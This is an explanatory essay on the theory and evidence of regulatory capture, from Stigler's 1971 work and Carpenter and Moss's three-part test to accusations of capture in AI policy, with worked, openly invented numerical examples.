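# How to tell whether AI policy has been captured: signs from the study of regulatory capture

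## What regulatory capture is

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest deliberately turns public regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars first developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century by studying American railroads, airlines and trucking. Critics have since alleged capture in banking, offshore oil and medicines, and recently in artificial intelligence (AI), where people who want opposite policies accuse one another of it.

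A regulator is a public body with legal power over some private activity. Typically, a legislature passes a statute with a broad aim, such as safe medicines or fair freight rates, and leaves the detail to an agency, which writes rules, issues licences, inspects firms and punishes offenders. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, decides which medicines companies may sell. Such decisions can be worth a lot of money to a few firms while costing each member of the public very little, and theories of capture start from that imbalance.

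The United States once limited oil imports with quotas, which the economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, estimated cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans at the time. A refiner with millions at stake had good reason to pay for lobbyists, while a motorist had almost no reason to find out that the quotas existed, let alone to vote based on them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that industry groups have more resources than the diffuse public and more to gain from influencing legislation. AI also meets three conditions that the paper says strengthen this tendency: the technology changes quickly, firms know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

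### Stigler's theory of acquired regulation

Stigler proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly to its advantage. Many economists of his day assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public, and that bad regulation was a failed attempt to do so. Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state offers its power to compel, and an industry can profit from that power in four ways: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing.

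Stigler expected most industries to want barriers more than money, because newcomers can claim a share of any subsidy. He used this to explain the oil quotas. A cash subsidy of half what the quotas cost would have been worth as much to the refiners if they hadn't had to split it with every new refinery that opened. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that licensed American airlines, which had not let any new trunk carrier start up since its creation in 1938.

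Politicians supply the regulation because refusing puts their seats at risk. A representative who turns down ten large industries faces a well-funded effort by each to elect somebody more obliging, while most of the voters who gained from the refusal never hear of it. In return for the regulation, the industries provide votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

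One of Stigler's two statistical cases concerns trucks. By the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads, every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served a single railroad station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds for one that served two or more. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found them looser where farmers, a powerful lobby, had more trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks threatened the railroads mainly on short trips), and where highways were better. All three relationships were statistically significant. If Stigler read them correctly, the railroads had obtained regulation of a competing industry.

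Political scientists had noticed something similar earlier. Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the railroads had made the Interstate Commerce Commission, their own regulator, serve their interests. In 1955 Marver Bernstein described regulatory commissions as going through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and feeble old age. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argues in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014) that this biological image is misleading, because Bernstein described a takeover by firms, not a decline from within.

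Stigler gave an economic reason to expect such takeovers. His 1971 article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Events soon went against the stronger version of his claim. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the controls on airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, the kind of rules that, on his theory, incumbents had bought and could keep. Meanwhile the consumer and environmental movements won new regulation over industry's opposition. The economist Sam Peltzman put the theory into mathematical form in 1976. In his version, regulators have to please consumers as well as producers, so an industry gets only part of what it wants. Peltzman also concedes, according to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that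 the original theory has no role for public-interest advocates. Yet groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club have plainly helped to shape environmental rules.

### Carpenter and Moss's definition

For decades, writers used the word "capture" loosely, for corruption, for lobbying of any kind, or for regulation that had failed. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss tried to define it precisely. They describe capture as a process, or the result of a process, in which a regulated industry, through its own "intent and action", turns regulation "consistently or repeatedly" from serving the public interest to serving the industry's.

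The phrase "consistently or repeatedly" in that definition rules out a single favourable decision, which any firm may win. "Public interest" rules out cases where the policy that firms want is also best for the public. Carpenter and Moss do not say what the public interest is. Some people would look to the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others to the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics. Anyone who alleges capture must offer what they call a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what would serve the public that is specific enough for someone else to show it to be wrong.

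"Intent and action" is the most demanding part of the definition, because the industry, or some of it, must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. A company can profit from a rule it never asked for, through an official's mistake, a coincidence, or a side effect of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss accept that this requirement will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error. Their three-part test of evidence requires a model of the public interest, a policy shift away from it, and industry effort that plausibly caused part of the shift.

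The definition does not specify a method. Firms may use implicit bribes or threats, control of the information officials rely on, or what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook.

The definition also covers regulation "in law or application", so a legislature can be captured as well as an agency. Scholars differ on this point. Huntington and Bernstein wrote about agencies, but state legislatures set most of the truck limits that Stigler studied. Posner would use the word "capture" only when firms subvert their regulator. If lawmakers intended from the start to protect an industry from competition, he does not call it capture when an agency carries out their wishes, because the agency is doing its job. His usage has some merit, since an agency that disobeys lawmakers is a different problem from a legislature that complies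 with industry. But it would exclude any AI law that developers had shaped before a regulator existed, so the wider definition is more useful.

Carpenter and Moss write of "the regulated industry" but treat the phrase as shorthand for a wider range of possible captors. Labour unions can twist rules at the public's expense, as in Stigler's example of building trade unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. Activists can do so too, if they value safety or the environment more highly than the public does and get policy to follow their preference over the public's. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, lists think tanks, non-governmental organisations and academics beside the AI industry among those trying to influence regulation. A charity devoted to one AI danger could in principle capture a government body just as a developer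 could. Carpenter and Moss add that industry has a special position with respect to regulation, and most of the research concerns business.

### Entry barriers, corrosion and degree

Stigler and his forerunners worried about entry-barrier capture, in which regulation protects established firms from competitors. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to admit new airlines, though Carpenter and Moss consider even that case unproven. In corrosive capture, firms instead get rules weakened, delayed, left unenforced or removed. Carpenter and Moss cite a plausible instance from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal bank regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. In AI policy, entry-barrier capture might produce a licence that only the largest developers could afford. Corrosive capture might quietly remove a requirement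 to test models before release.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the other kind, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and applies across many industries, and firms mostly experience such regulation as a cost. Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, objects that the older theorists would not have recognised a failure to regulate as capture. Carpenter and Moss themselves say that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters repeatedly elect politicians who promise it than when an agency loosens the rules on its own initiative.

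Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, a special interest has made regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Carpenter, writing on ProMarket, gave the FDA's oversight of medical devices as an example. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. An example would be a rule that shut every newcomer out of an industry and left consumers worse off on balance.

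Moss and Carpenter define the distinction algebraically. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the further loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some minimum, *η*, which may be zero. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below *η*, and weak otherwise. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs 60 and the minimum zero. Capture is weak if it causes a loss of 30, because the public is still 10 better off than it would be without the rule, but strong if it causes a loss of 50, which leaves the public 10 worse off. The distinction depends only on the outcome for the public, so capture could be weak even if officials acted wholly in the industry's interest, provided the rules did more good than harm.

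The remedy depends on both distinctions. Stigler's followers tended to conclude that captured regulations should be abolished, which makes sense for strong capture that creates barriers to entry. Where firms have hollowed out the rules that bind them, abolishing what remains would help them further. Moss and Carpenter suggest replacing the regulator in that case, as France did with its medicines agency after the scandal over the drug Mediator. They suspect that strong capture of either kind is rare.

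### When governments change their AI priorities

Much of the argument about capture in AI policy concerns what governments prioritize, as well as how strict their rules are. An AI priority shift is a change in the AI risks or aims that a government body treats as most important. It shows in the body's mandate, rules, budget or enforcement.

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to address AI risks of every kind, including social harms, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a select committee (UK Parliament, 2025), he listed the risks it would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were outside the institute's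 remit.

The parties disagreed about whether anything had changed. In a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, Kyle said that the new name fitted priorities the team had always had. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* linked the move to a series of announcements that large AI companies were taking their models into national security work. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that Kyle had announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic at the same time. One can read all this as companies steering a public body toward work that suited them, or equally as a government that had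 come to think crime and national security more pressing than bias and needed a developer's cooperation to study them.

It is hard to judge whether a shift in priorities serves the public, partly because there is no agreed ranking of AI risks to measure it against. *Brainrot* describes choosing which risks to tackle first as a triage problem that is open to capture by industry or other interest groups. Someone who ranks discrimination first and someone who ranks biological weapons first will disagree about whether the British change served the public, even before they ask who brought it about.

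Another part is that AI companies could gain from almost any outcome. VandeHei and Allen's December 2026 column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture. From the left, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict rules might keep out smaller rivals, and lax rules would save every company money, so people can allege capture whether a government tightens the rules or loosens them.

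People also tend to allege capture when they lose. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, gave the same definition of capture to interest groups that had taken part in making 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, and asked whether they would describe the process as captured. Groups involved in the same decision answered differently, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. Wallach is more critical, arguing that an accusation of capture spares the accuser from having to show why a policy is bad, because anyone who defends it can be dismissed as a tool of special interests. Still, Yackee's result does not show that the losers were mistaken, since an agency that industry really had captured would also disappoint some groups, who would be right to call it captured.

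## Why benefit to an industry does not prove capture

The groups in Yackee's study judged the FDA's process partly by whether they had won. In a 1975 note, Stigler recommended a similar method to economists. He told them to work out who gains from a policy, who loses and by how much, and to infer the policy's purpose from the answer. He argued that a policy's announced goals sometimes have nothing to do with what it achieves, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." By this method, a safety rule that ruins small firms and enriches large ones was intended to enrich large firms.

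The rule is attractive because lawmakers seldom admit to favouring an industry, whereas anyone with the data can measure its profits. Stigler also said that it would count against his theory if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action kept losing to a group with less to gain and higher costs.

Carpenter and Moss describe how later economists used the rule. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that federal rules on workplace safety and the environment hurt small firms and Southern industries more than others, and called this predation. They rejected the idea that the uneven effects were an innocent by-product, partly because they thought the agencies enforced the rules unevenly for political reasons. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi observed that once large firms complied with federal limits on cotton dust in workplaces, they stopped asking for changes. He presumed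 that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out.

The economist Roger Noll explained the flaw in this reasoning in 1989. All regulation redistributes income, so someone always gains, and an organisation usually represents them. A researcher who looks for winners and then credits them with the policy is almost certain to find some, even if they had no influence on it. Noll called this "the lurking danger of tautology". AI companies could gain from either strict or lax rules, so a researcher following Stigler's rule would find a beneficiary in the industry either way, without learning whether the industry had brought about the decision.

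Moss and Decker (2014), in *Capturing History*, warn of a related kind of circular reasoning. One scholar uses Stigler's theory to infer that an industry was behind some old policy. Another then cites that policy as historical evidence for the theory, although the theory was the only evidence that the industry was behind it.

### Carpenter's model of a learning regulator

A single benefit proves little, and even a lasting tilt toward large, established firms need not be a sign of capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) used a mathematical model to show that larger and older firms would still get better treatment if no firm had any influence over the regulator and all firms were identical in quality and political power.

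His main example is the approval of new drugs. The agency in the model knows what share of patients a drug will cure, but not how dangerous the drug is. It learns from clinical trials, where the harm it observes depends partly on the drug's true danger and partly on chance. If *x* is the total harm observed by time *t*, the agency's best estimate of the danger is

(*m*/*s* + *x*/*σ*²) ÷ (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

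Here *m* is the average danger of new drugs, *s* measures how much danger varies from one drug to another, and *σ*² measures how much chance affects the trial results. The estimate starts at *m* and moves toward the observed rate of harm, *x*/*t*, as the trials go on. The agency's remaining uncertainty is 1 ÷ (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²). If *s* and *σ*² are both 4, an invented value, the uncertainty falls from 4 at the start to 2 after one period and 1 after three.

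Approval is irreversible in the model. If the agency approves a drug that harms people, it loses its reputation for protecting the public, and a recall does not restore that reputation. But delay also hurts the agency, because patients who want the drug put pressure on it, both directly and through politicians. The agency gains *A* from satisfying them. It loses *µ*/*δ* in total from a drug that does harm at a rate *µ*, where *δ* is the rate at which it discounts the future, so an agency that knew *µ* would approve any drug for which *µ* was less than *δA*. But the agency has only an estimate of *µ*, and further trials might show that the drug is more harmful. It therefore waits until the estimate is below *δA* by a margin that shrinks as the uncertainty does. To keep capture out of the basic model, Carpenter makes *A* the same whichever firm submits the drug.

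Large firms nevertheless gain from being familiar to the agency. A drug's danger depends partly on how careful its maker is, and the agency learns more about a maker from each drug the maker submits. Large companies submit more drugs, so the agency is less uncertain about their next one and needs a smaller margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *δA* is 10, and that the agency wants an estimate below 9 from a company it knows well but below 7 from a newcomer. If both submit a drug with an estimated danger of 8, the agency approves the familiar company's drug and keeps testing the other. It would approve the familiar company's drug even if a slightly poor safety record raised the estimate to 8.5. Carpenter proves that familiarity can outweigh a bad reputation, though only up to a point, and mainly for drugs that win approval early. A body that licensed AI models would have the same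 reason to approve one developer's tenth model faster than another's first.

Firms that enter a market early also have an advantage, which comes from patients. Carpenter assumes that people who already have a drug that works for them stop pressing for another, so a new drug newly satisfies only the people it cures whom every earlier drug failed to cure. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, and each new drug cures 40% of patients, including 40% of those whom earlier drugs failed. The first drug satisfies 40,000 people, the second another 24,000 and the third another 14,400. The agency gains less from approving each successive drug, so it takes longer each time, and the largest drop in its gain comes straight after the first drug. For the agency to gain as much from the second drug as from the first, the second would have to cure two-thirds of patients. Carpenter's full version also takes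 account of drugs that the agency expects in future, which this example leaves out. Large companies have more capital and tend to enter new markets sooner, so they get this advantage more often.

The assumption that satisfied patients stop lobbying is a strong one, but Carpenter supports it with the history of AIDS drugs. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing a drug called ddI. To protest the price of AZT, a drug the FDA had already approved, they chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. The manufacturer then cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

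A regulator that is still learning rarely approves anything quickly. Slow review hurts small firms because a start-up with one product may run out of money during a delay that an established company can survive.

Carpenter acknowledges that the model takes the flow of new drugs as given, whereas real companies decide what to submit partly by guessing what the regulator will accept. He also notes that the familiarity result might fail if officials let their first impression of a company influence all their later judgments of it. The model also does not show that the FDA is free of capture. When Carpenter adds political influence to it, influential firms gain even more from entering a market early. The two mechanisms can work together, so finding one does not rule out the other.

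Carpenter suggests ways to tell these explanations from capture. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink, perhaps to nothing, when a researcher compares firms with equal numbers of past submissions. If pressure from patients explains early entrants' advantage, it should be greatest for diseases whose patients are well organised, whereas under capture it should depend on how well organised the producers are. The evidence Carpenter had in 2004 was suggestive at best. Mary Olson had studied drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and found quicker approvals for firms with more applications, as his model implies, but also for firms with more employees, which capture theory would explain just as easily. She thought regulators were using both as clues to a drug's quality.

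### Other reasons why policy matches an industry's wishes

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter complains that generations of researchers have shown a correlation between policy and the wishes of industry without showing that capture caused it. Sometimes an industry and the public want the same thing. Airlines and passengers both want planes not to collide, so a rule that prevents collisions can be popular with airlines and still serve the public.

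A rule that benefits an industry may also survive through inertia. Viscusi thought the cotton dust standard had survived because large firms liked the barrier to entry. Carpenter and Moss reply that almost any American policy is hard to change, because a bill must pass both chambers of Congress, get past a filibuster and avoid a veto, and an agency must follow lengthy procedures to rewrite a rule. The public may also have supported the standard. Officials can benefit a company by mistake, too. One who overestimated how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous AI model might set a legal threshold too high and exempt a company that never asked for an exemption.

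Politicians may also favour business because voters elected them to do so. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, in the same book, examined the federal agency that inspects American mines, which critics accuse of going easy on mine owners until an accident forces it to act. They found that the agency's conduct also changed with the party in power and public concern about safety. Wallach quotes their phrase for this alternative to capture, "electorally sanctioned pro-business government".

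Christopher Carrigan makes a similar argument about the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. He shows that the agency's emphasis on producing energy had broad public support, and that it was carrying out its mandate when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling. Capture had seemed obvious because some of the agency's officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from the companies they oversaw. Carrigan's argument doesn't rule out capture, since an industry can capture the legislators who write a mandate, but it means that anyone alleging capture has to look beyond the agency.

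Firms may also get their way because they are right, or because they have information the regulator needs. Wallach criticises one chapter of the book for having no way to distinguish illegitimate capture from "business winning arguments legitimately". Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where a regulator may have to rely on companies for information and give them some of what they want in return. McCarty argues that this can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

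### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test separates capture from most of these alternatives. It requires a defeasible model of the public interest and a policy shift away from that interest. It also requires evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

When an industry and the public want the same policy, adopting it does not move policy away from the public interest. An industry can also benefit from a rule that stays in place, in which case policy has not changed, though the case is different if the industry blocked a reform. And if the industry benefits because officials made a mistake or voters got what they asked for, it did not cause the result.

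Most allegations of capture offer evidence of the industry's motive rather than its actions. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father's murder, the police have a reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him. They quote the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Even a written statement of intent can fall short. In 1892 a railroad lawyer predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to the railroads' view, but his prediction doesn't show that it did. Bad policy doesn't prove capture either. An article on ProMarket points out that rules may cost more than they are worth even when no one has captured the regulator.

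No one can run a randomised experiment on the passage of a law, so causes will usually remain uncertain. Carpenter and Moss accept this, and ask scholars to say which of the three parts they have failed to show and to limit their claims accordingly.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest of the American cases to meeting the test. An article from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, calls the Board a compliant ally of the industry. The public-interest part of the case is fairly strong, since Wallach reports a consensus that the public benefited when the government dismantled the controls and flying became affordable to many more people.

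The Board's decisions also undoubtedly favoured the existing airlines. At a Senate hearing in February 1975, Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Department of Justice, blamed the Board's wide discretion and how the Board had used it. He said regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the businesses they regulated. Baker's opinion was informed, but he was describing a pattern among agencies, which does not show what any airline did to obtain a particular decision.

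Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof that the airlines themselves did enough to cause the policy "remains elusive".

The way the Board's controls ended is also hard to explain by capture. Wallach, drawing on a 1985 history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, writes that the heads of the most heavily criticised commissions came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves, while the industries resisted surprisingly little. An agency controlled by the airlines would probably not have exposed them to competition. The airlines may have once controlled the Board and then lost that control, or its officials may have sincerely believed that limiting competition was good for passengers, in which case the policy was a mistake.

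### The Federal Radio Commission

Scholars also treated a 1927 decision of the Federal Radio Commission as a classic case of capture, but the evidence in this case turned out to be much weaker. After it became clear in July 1926 that the Department of Commerce had no legal power to assign frequencies, many stations moved to whichever ones they preferred, and Congress created the commission to restore order. In its first annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) described having to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, after finding 41 American stations on or overlapping the six wavelengths assigned to Canada. It could have widened the broadcast band to make room for more stations, but decided against it.

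Stigler's rule easily explains American broadcast regulation, since scarce frequencies protect existing broadcasters from competition. One commissioner said publicly that there was no present hope for several hundred applicants who wanted to build new stations. The economist Thomas Hazlett was the leading proponent of the capture account. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), he argued against the common view that the regulation had been a blunder by policymakers who misunderstood property rights.

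Moss and Decker went back to the historical record. In Wallach's summary of their findings, radio engineers opposed a wider band because they feared interference from the new channels, manufacturers because it might make existing sets obsolete, and amateur operators because commercial stations would take more of the usable spectrum. The broadcasters, who were supposed to have engineered the decision, were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Hazlett had relied heavily on a single magazine, *Radio Broadcast*. Moss and Carpenter describe the evidence of capture in this episode as "essentially zero". They add that broadcasters would hardly have needed improper pressure to get a decision that listeners, manufacturers and every other major group already favoured.

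The commission's own report is largely consistent with this. The commission held public hearings from 29 March to 1 April 1927 and recorded "united opposition" to widening the band among representatives of the radio art, science and industry. Participants in the hearings included the National Association of Broadcasters, General Electric, the amateurs' American Radio Relay League, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Chicago Federation of Labor.

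The agency may have overstated the opposition to a wider band, since agencies have reason to exaggerate the support for their decisions, and the opposition cannot have been wholly united if some broadcasters wanted the change. The groups were not entirely separate either, as the list of participants shows that Frank D. Scott was general counsel to both the broadcasters' and the manufacturers' associations. But the amateurs also opposed the wider band, and they had no obvious stake in the broadcasters' profits.

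Moss and Decker's finding concerns only the decision about the width of the band, and the historian Richard John, writing on ProMarket in 2025, accepts their account of it. Hazlett's argument is broader. According to a second Hoover Institution article, he argues in his later book, *The Political Spectrum*, that the Department of Commerce had already found a way to recognise stations' property rights in the early 1920s, and that chaos on the airwaves therefore does not explain why Congress created the commission. Evidence about the width of the band can't settle whether he is right about that.

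### How far a sign should move a verdict

No single sign proves capture, but the likelihood ratio measures how much each one should count. This ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if there is capture, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Multiplying the odds of capture before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The numbers that follow are invented to show the method.

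Suppose the odds that an agency is captured are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. We then learn that it has hired a senior official from the industry, a move between business and government known as a revolving door. If captured agencies make such a hire with probability 0.9, and uncaptured agencies do so with probability 0.6 because they too need people who understand the business, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The odds become 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%.

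Leaked documents later show that the agency secretly adopted industry-written text against its own staff's advice. If the probability of this is 0.3 under capture and 0.03 without it, the evidence multiplies the odds of capture by 10, bringing them to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. Even captured agencies secretly adopt industry text much less often than they make revolving-door hires, but doing so is much stronger evidence of capture because uncaptured agencies hardly ever do it.

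The table below treats each sign separately, starting from 25% each time. It also includes benefit to the industry, which is nearly certain with or without capture if Noll is right.

| Sign (all numbers invented) | Probability if captured | Probability if not captured | Verdict if the sign is present | Verdict if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy benefits the industry | 0.98 | 0.90 | 27% | 6% |
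| The agency hires a senior official from the industry | 0.90 | 0.60 | 33% | 8% |
| The agency secretly adopts industry text against staff advice | 0.30 | 0.03 | 77% | 19% |

Benefit to the industry is only weak evidence of capture. Carpenter calls evidence "observationally equivalent" when it fits capture and rival explanations equally well, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. Checking who benefits is still useful, because capture becomes hard to believe if the industry gained nothing. Finding secret text, by contrast, is strong evidence of capture, but failing to find it does little to clear an agency, since most captured agencies in this example have none.

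Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the signs are independent, both among captured agencies and among uncaptured ones. Often they aren't, because they share a cause. An agency that lacks technical knowledge will hire from the industry and hold many private meetings with it, even if nobody has captured it. Suppose that frequent meetings, like the hire, have a probability of 0.9 in a captured agency and 0.6 in an uncaptured one. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 would raise the probability of capture from 25% to 43%.

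But suppose a shortage of expertise causes both signs, so that among agencies that have hired from the industry, 95% of the captured ones and 90% of the honest ones also hold frequent meetings. The likelihood ratio for the meetings is then only about 1.06, and the probability of capture rises from 33% to 35%. The ratio for each new sign must therefore be based on how likely that sign is given the signs already counted. The 83% above is correct only if 0.3 and 0.03 are the probabilities for agencies that have already made a revolving-door hire.

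### The risk of missing real capture

A firm that captures its regulator has good reason to hide it, so a test that requires evidence of intent may miss the firms that hide it best. Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding", though mainly because the public interest is hard to identify. He notes that, even by their own account, probably no case meets it without controversy. Kwak accepts that the cultural capture he describes may fall outside the definition, but he considers it pervasive and important to study.

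Carpenter and Moss accept that risk because they think false alarms are the more common error. They add that scholars need strict standards to improve on journalistic claims. They also warn that false alarms can do harm, because people who allege capture casually tend to demand that the government abandon the regulation when reform might have been enough.

Their claim about which error is more common is hard to check. Moss and Decker showed that one famous accusation had almost no evidence behind it, but nobody can count the captures that went undetected. The disagreement matters less if the test applies only to unqualified claims that capture has occurred. Carpenter and Moss themselves say that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data. Someone who puts the probability of capture at 33% has not shown that it happened, but has enough reason to ask for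 the agency's records.

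## Measuring departure from the public interest

An agency's records show what it did, but judging whether it departed from the public interest also requires a baseline, an account of what it would have done if it had been serving the public. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture for such a baseline, in the form of a defeasible model. An analyst should choose the baseline before looking at the results, since it is easy to try several and report the one that makes the agency look worst. The main candidates are the purpose written in a statute, the settled preferences of majorities, and the calculations of welfare economics.

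### The purpose written in a statute

In a later essay on ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for the public interest in laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from the statute's purpose and toward the industry. The legal scholar Sidney Shapiro uses much the same standard in *Old and New Capture*, judging regulators against the public interest "articulated in their statutory mission".

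The data for this baseline are the text of the law, court rulings on what it means, and the agency's rules, inspections and penalties. Suppose a law tells an agency to inspect every chemical plant once a year. The agency inspects 90% of plants a year in its first five years and 40% in the next five. By this baseline it has drifted by 50 percentage points, and anyone can check the figure. The baseline would be wrong if a court ruled that the law lets the agency decide how often to inspect.

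The figure doesn't show what caused the drift, which might have happened because the legislature halved the inspection budget. Carpenter points out that courts already compare agencies' decisions with legislative intent, but that researchers have done too little to find out how many departures come from industry pressure. He thinks courts are badly suited to finding out. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed giving the job to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, who have the power to investigate. Carpenter calls this a good start but worries that inspectors general are too busy. He would also like an executive order to set out criteria, because nobody has settled what the warning signs of capture are.

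A bigger problem is that an industry may have captured the statute itself. A Texas official who faithfully enforced the truck limits that Stigler studied would have shown no drift from the statute. Carpenter and Moss add that once an industry has tilted a statute, administering it in the public's favour is very hard. Their definition covers captured statutes, but Carpenter's later baseline reveals capture only in how an agency applies the law.

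The baseline also affects how serious a case looks. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture by how the public fares. On ProMarket, Carpenter instead calls capture strong when industry effectively writes and carries out the policy. If companies drafted a safety rule that did more good than harm, but less good than it should have, their capture of it would be weak by the first standard and strong by the second.

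### The settled preferences of majorities

Others judge the public interest by what citizens, or their elected representatives, repeatedly choose. Carpenter and Moss connect this idea to James Madison, who contrasted factions with the "permanent and aggregate interests of the community". Madison thought even a majority could be a faction if a passing passion moved it, so one election or one poll is not enough. An analyst needs to check whether the preference holds across several elections, legislative votes over several terms, or polls repeating the same question year after year.

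Carpenter and Moss cite a June 2010 Harris poll in which 73% of Americans supported stricter regulation of food safety, 69% supported it for banks and financial services, 68% for air and water pollution, and 54% for workplace health and safety. By this baseline, an agency that loosened food safety rules in 2010 went against the wishes of nearly three-quarters of the public.

The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Harris published it a few weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and not long after a financial crisis, so it may have recorded alarm more than settled opinion. "Stricter" means stricter than the existing rules, which few people know in any detail. The percentages also don't show which rules people had in mind or how much they would pay for stricter ones.

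Elections have a different weakness because they bundle issues. Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy gets its AI policy as well. Companies can also try to change public opinion. Carpenter and Moss apply the same three-part test to such shifts in the intellectual climate, but public opinion can't be used to measure harm when the companies have changed it.

### Costs and benefits

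Welfare economics adds up everyone's gains and losses, usually in money. The departure from the public interest is then the net benefit of the best available policy minus that of the policy the government adopted. An analyst needs to estimate how much harm a rule prevents, what people would pay to avoid that harm, and how much it costs to comply. This baseline is easy to challenge productively because better data can show that any of these estimates is wrong.

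A cost-benefit test can show that a statute is itself against the public interest. The American oil import quotas, for example, were lawful but fail the test. But the test works badly where nobody can estimate the probability of the harm, as with many of the risks from advanced AI. A simple total also ignores who bears the losses, so a policy that severely harmed a small minority could pass if it benefited everyone else a little. Carpenter warns that economists trained only in cost-benefit analysis are poorly equipped to measure capture.

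### Repeal by a legislature and erosion inside an agency

Suppose one country's legislature abolishes yearly inspections of chemical plants. In a neighbouring country, the law stays the same, but the agency quietly stops inspecting. The plants are equally dangerous in both countries. Carpenter and Moss think it plausible that the agency's neglect is more likely than the legislature's repeal to be capture, because voters have not approved it. They suggest that such neglect often happens because the agency has become more independent of the legislature, and perhaps less faithful to the law.

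The argument depends on the baseline used to measure the public interest. When a legislature repeals a rule, it changes the statute along with the policy, so the policy still matches the law. If voters keep supporting the repeal, the policy also matches majority preferences. When an agency stops enforcing a rule but the law and voters' preferences stay the same, the policy departs from both. A cost-benefit analyst would find the same loss in both countries and has less reason to treat them differently.

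### AI bodies with and without a statute

The first article of the European Union's AI Act lists its aims, which include improving the EU's internal market, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. An analyst can compare regulators' actions with those aims and with the specific duties that follow. The comparison is clearest for the duties, because the aims can conflict. For example, lawmakers amended the Act to postpone its high-risk duties, which delays protection but could also count as support for innovation.

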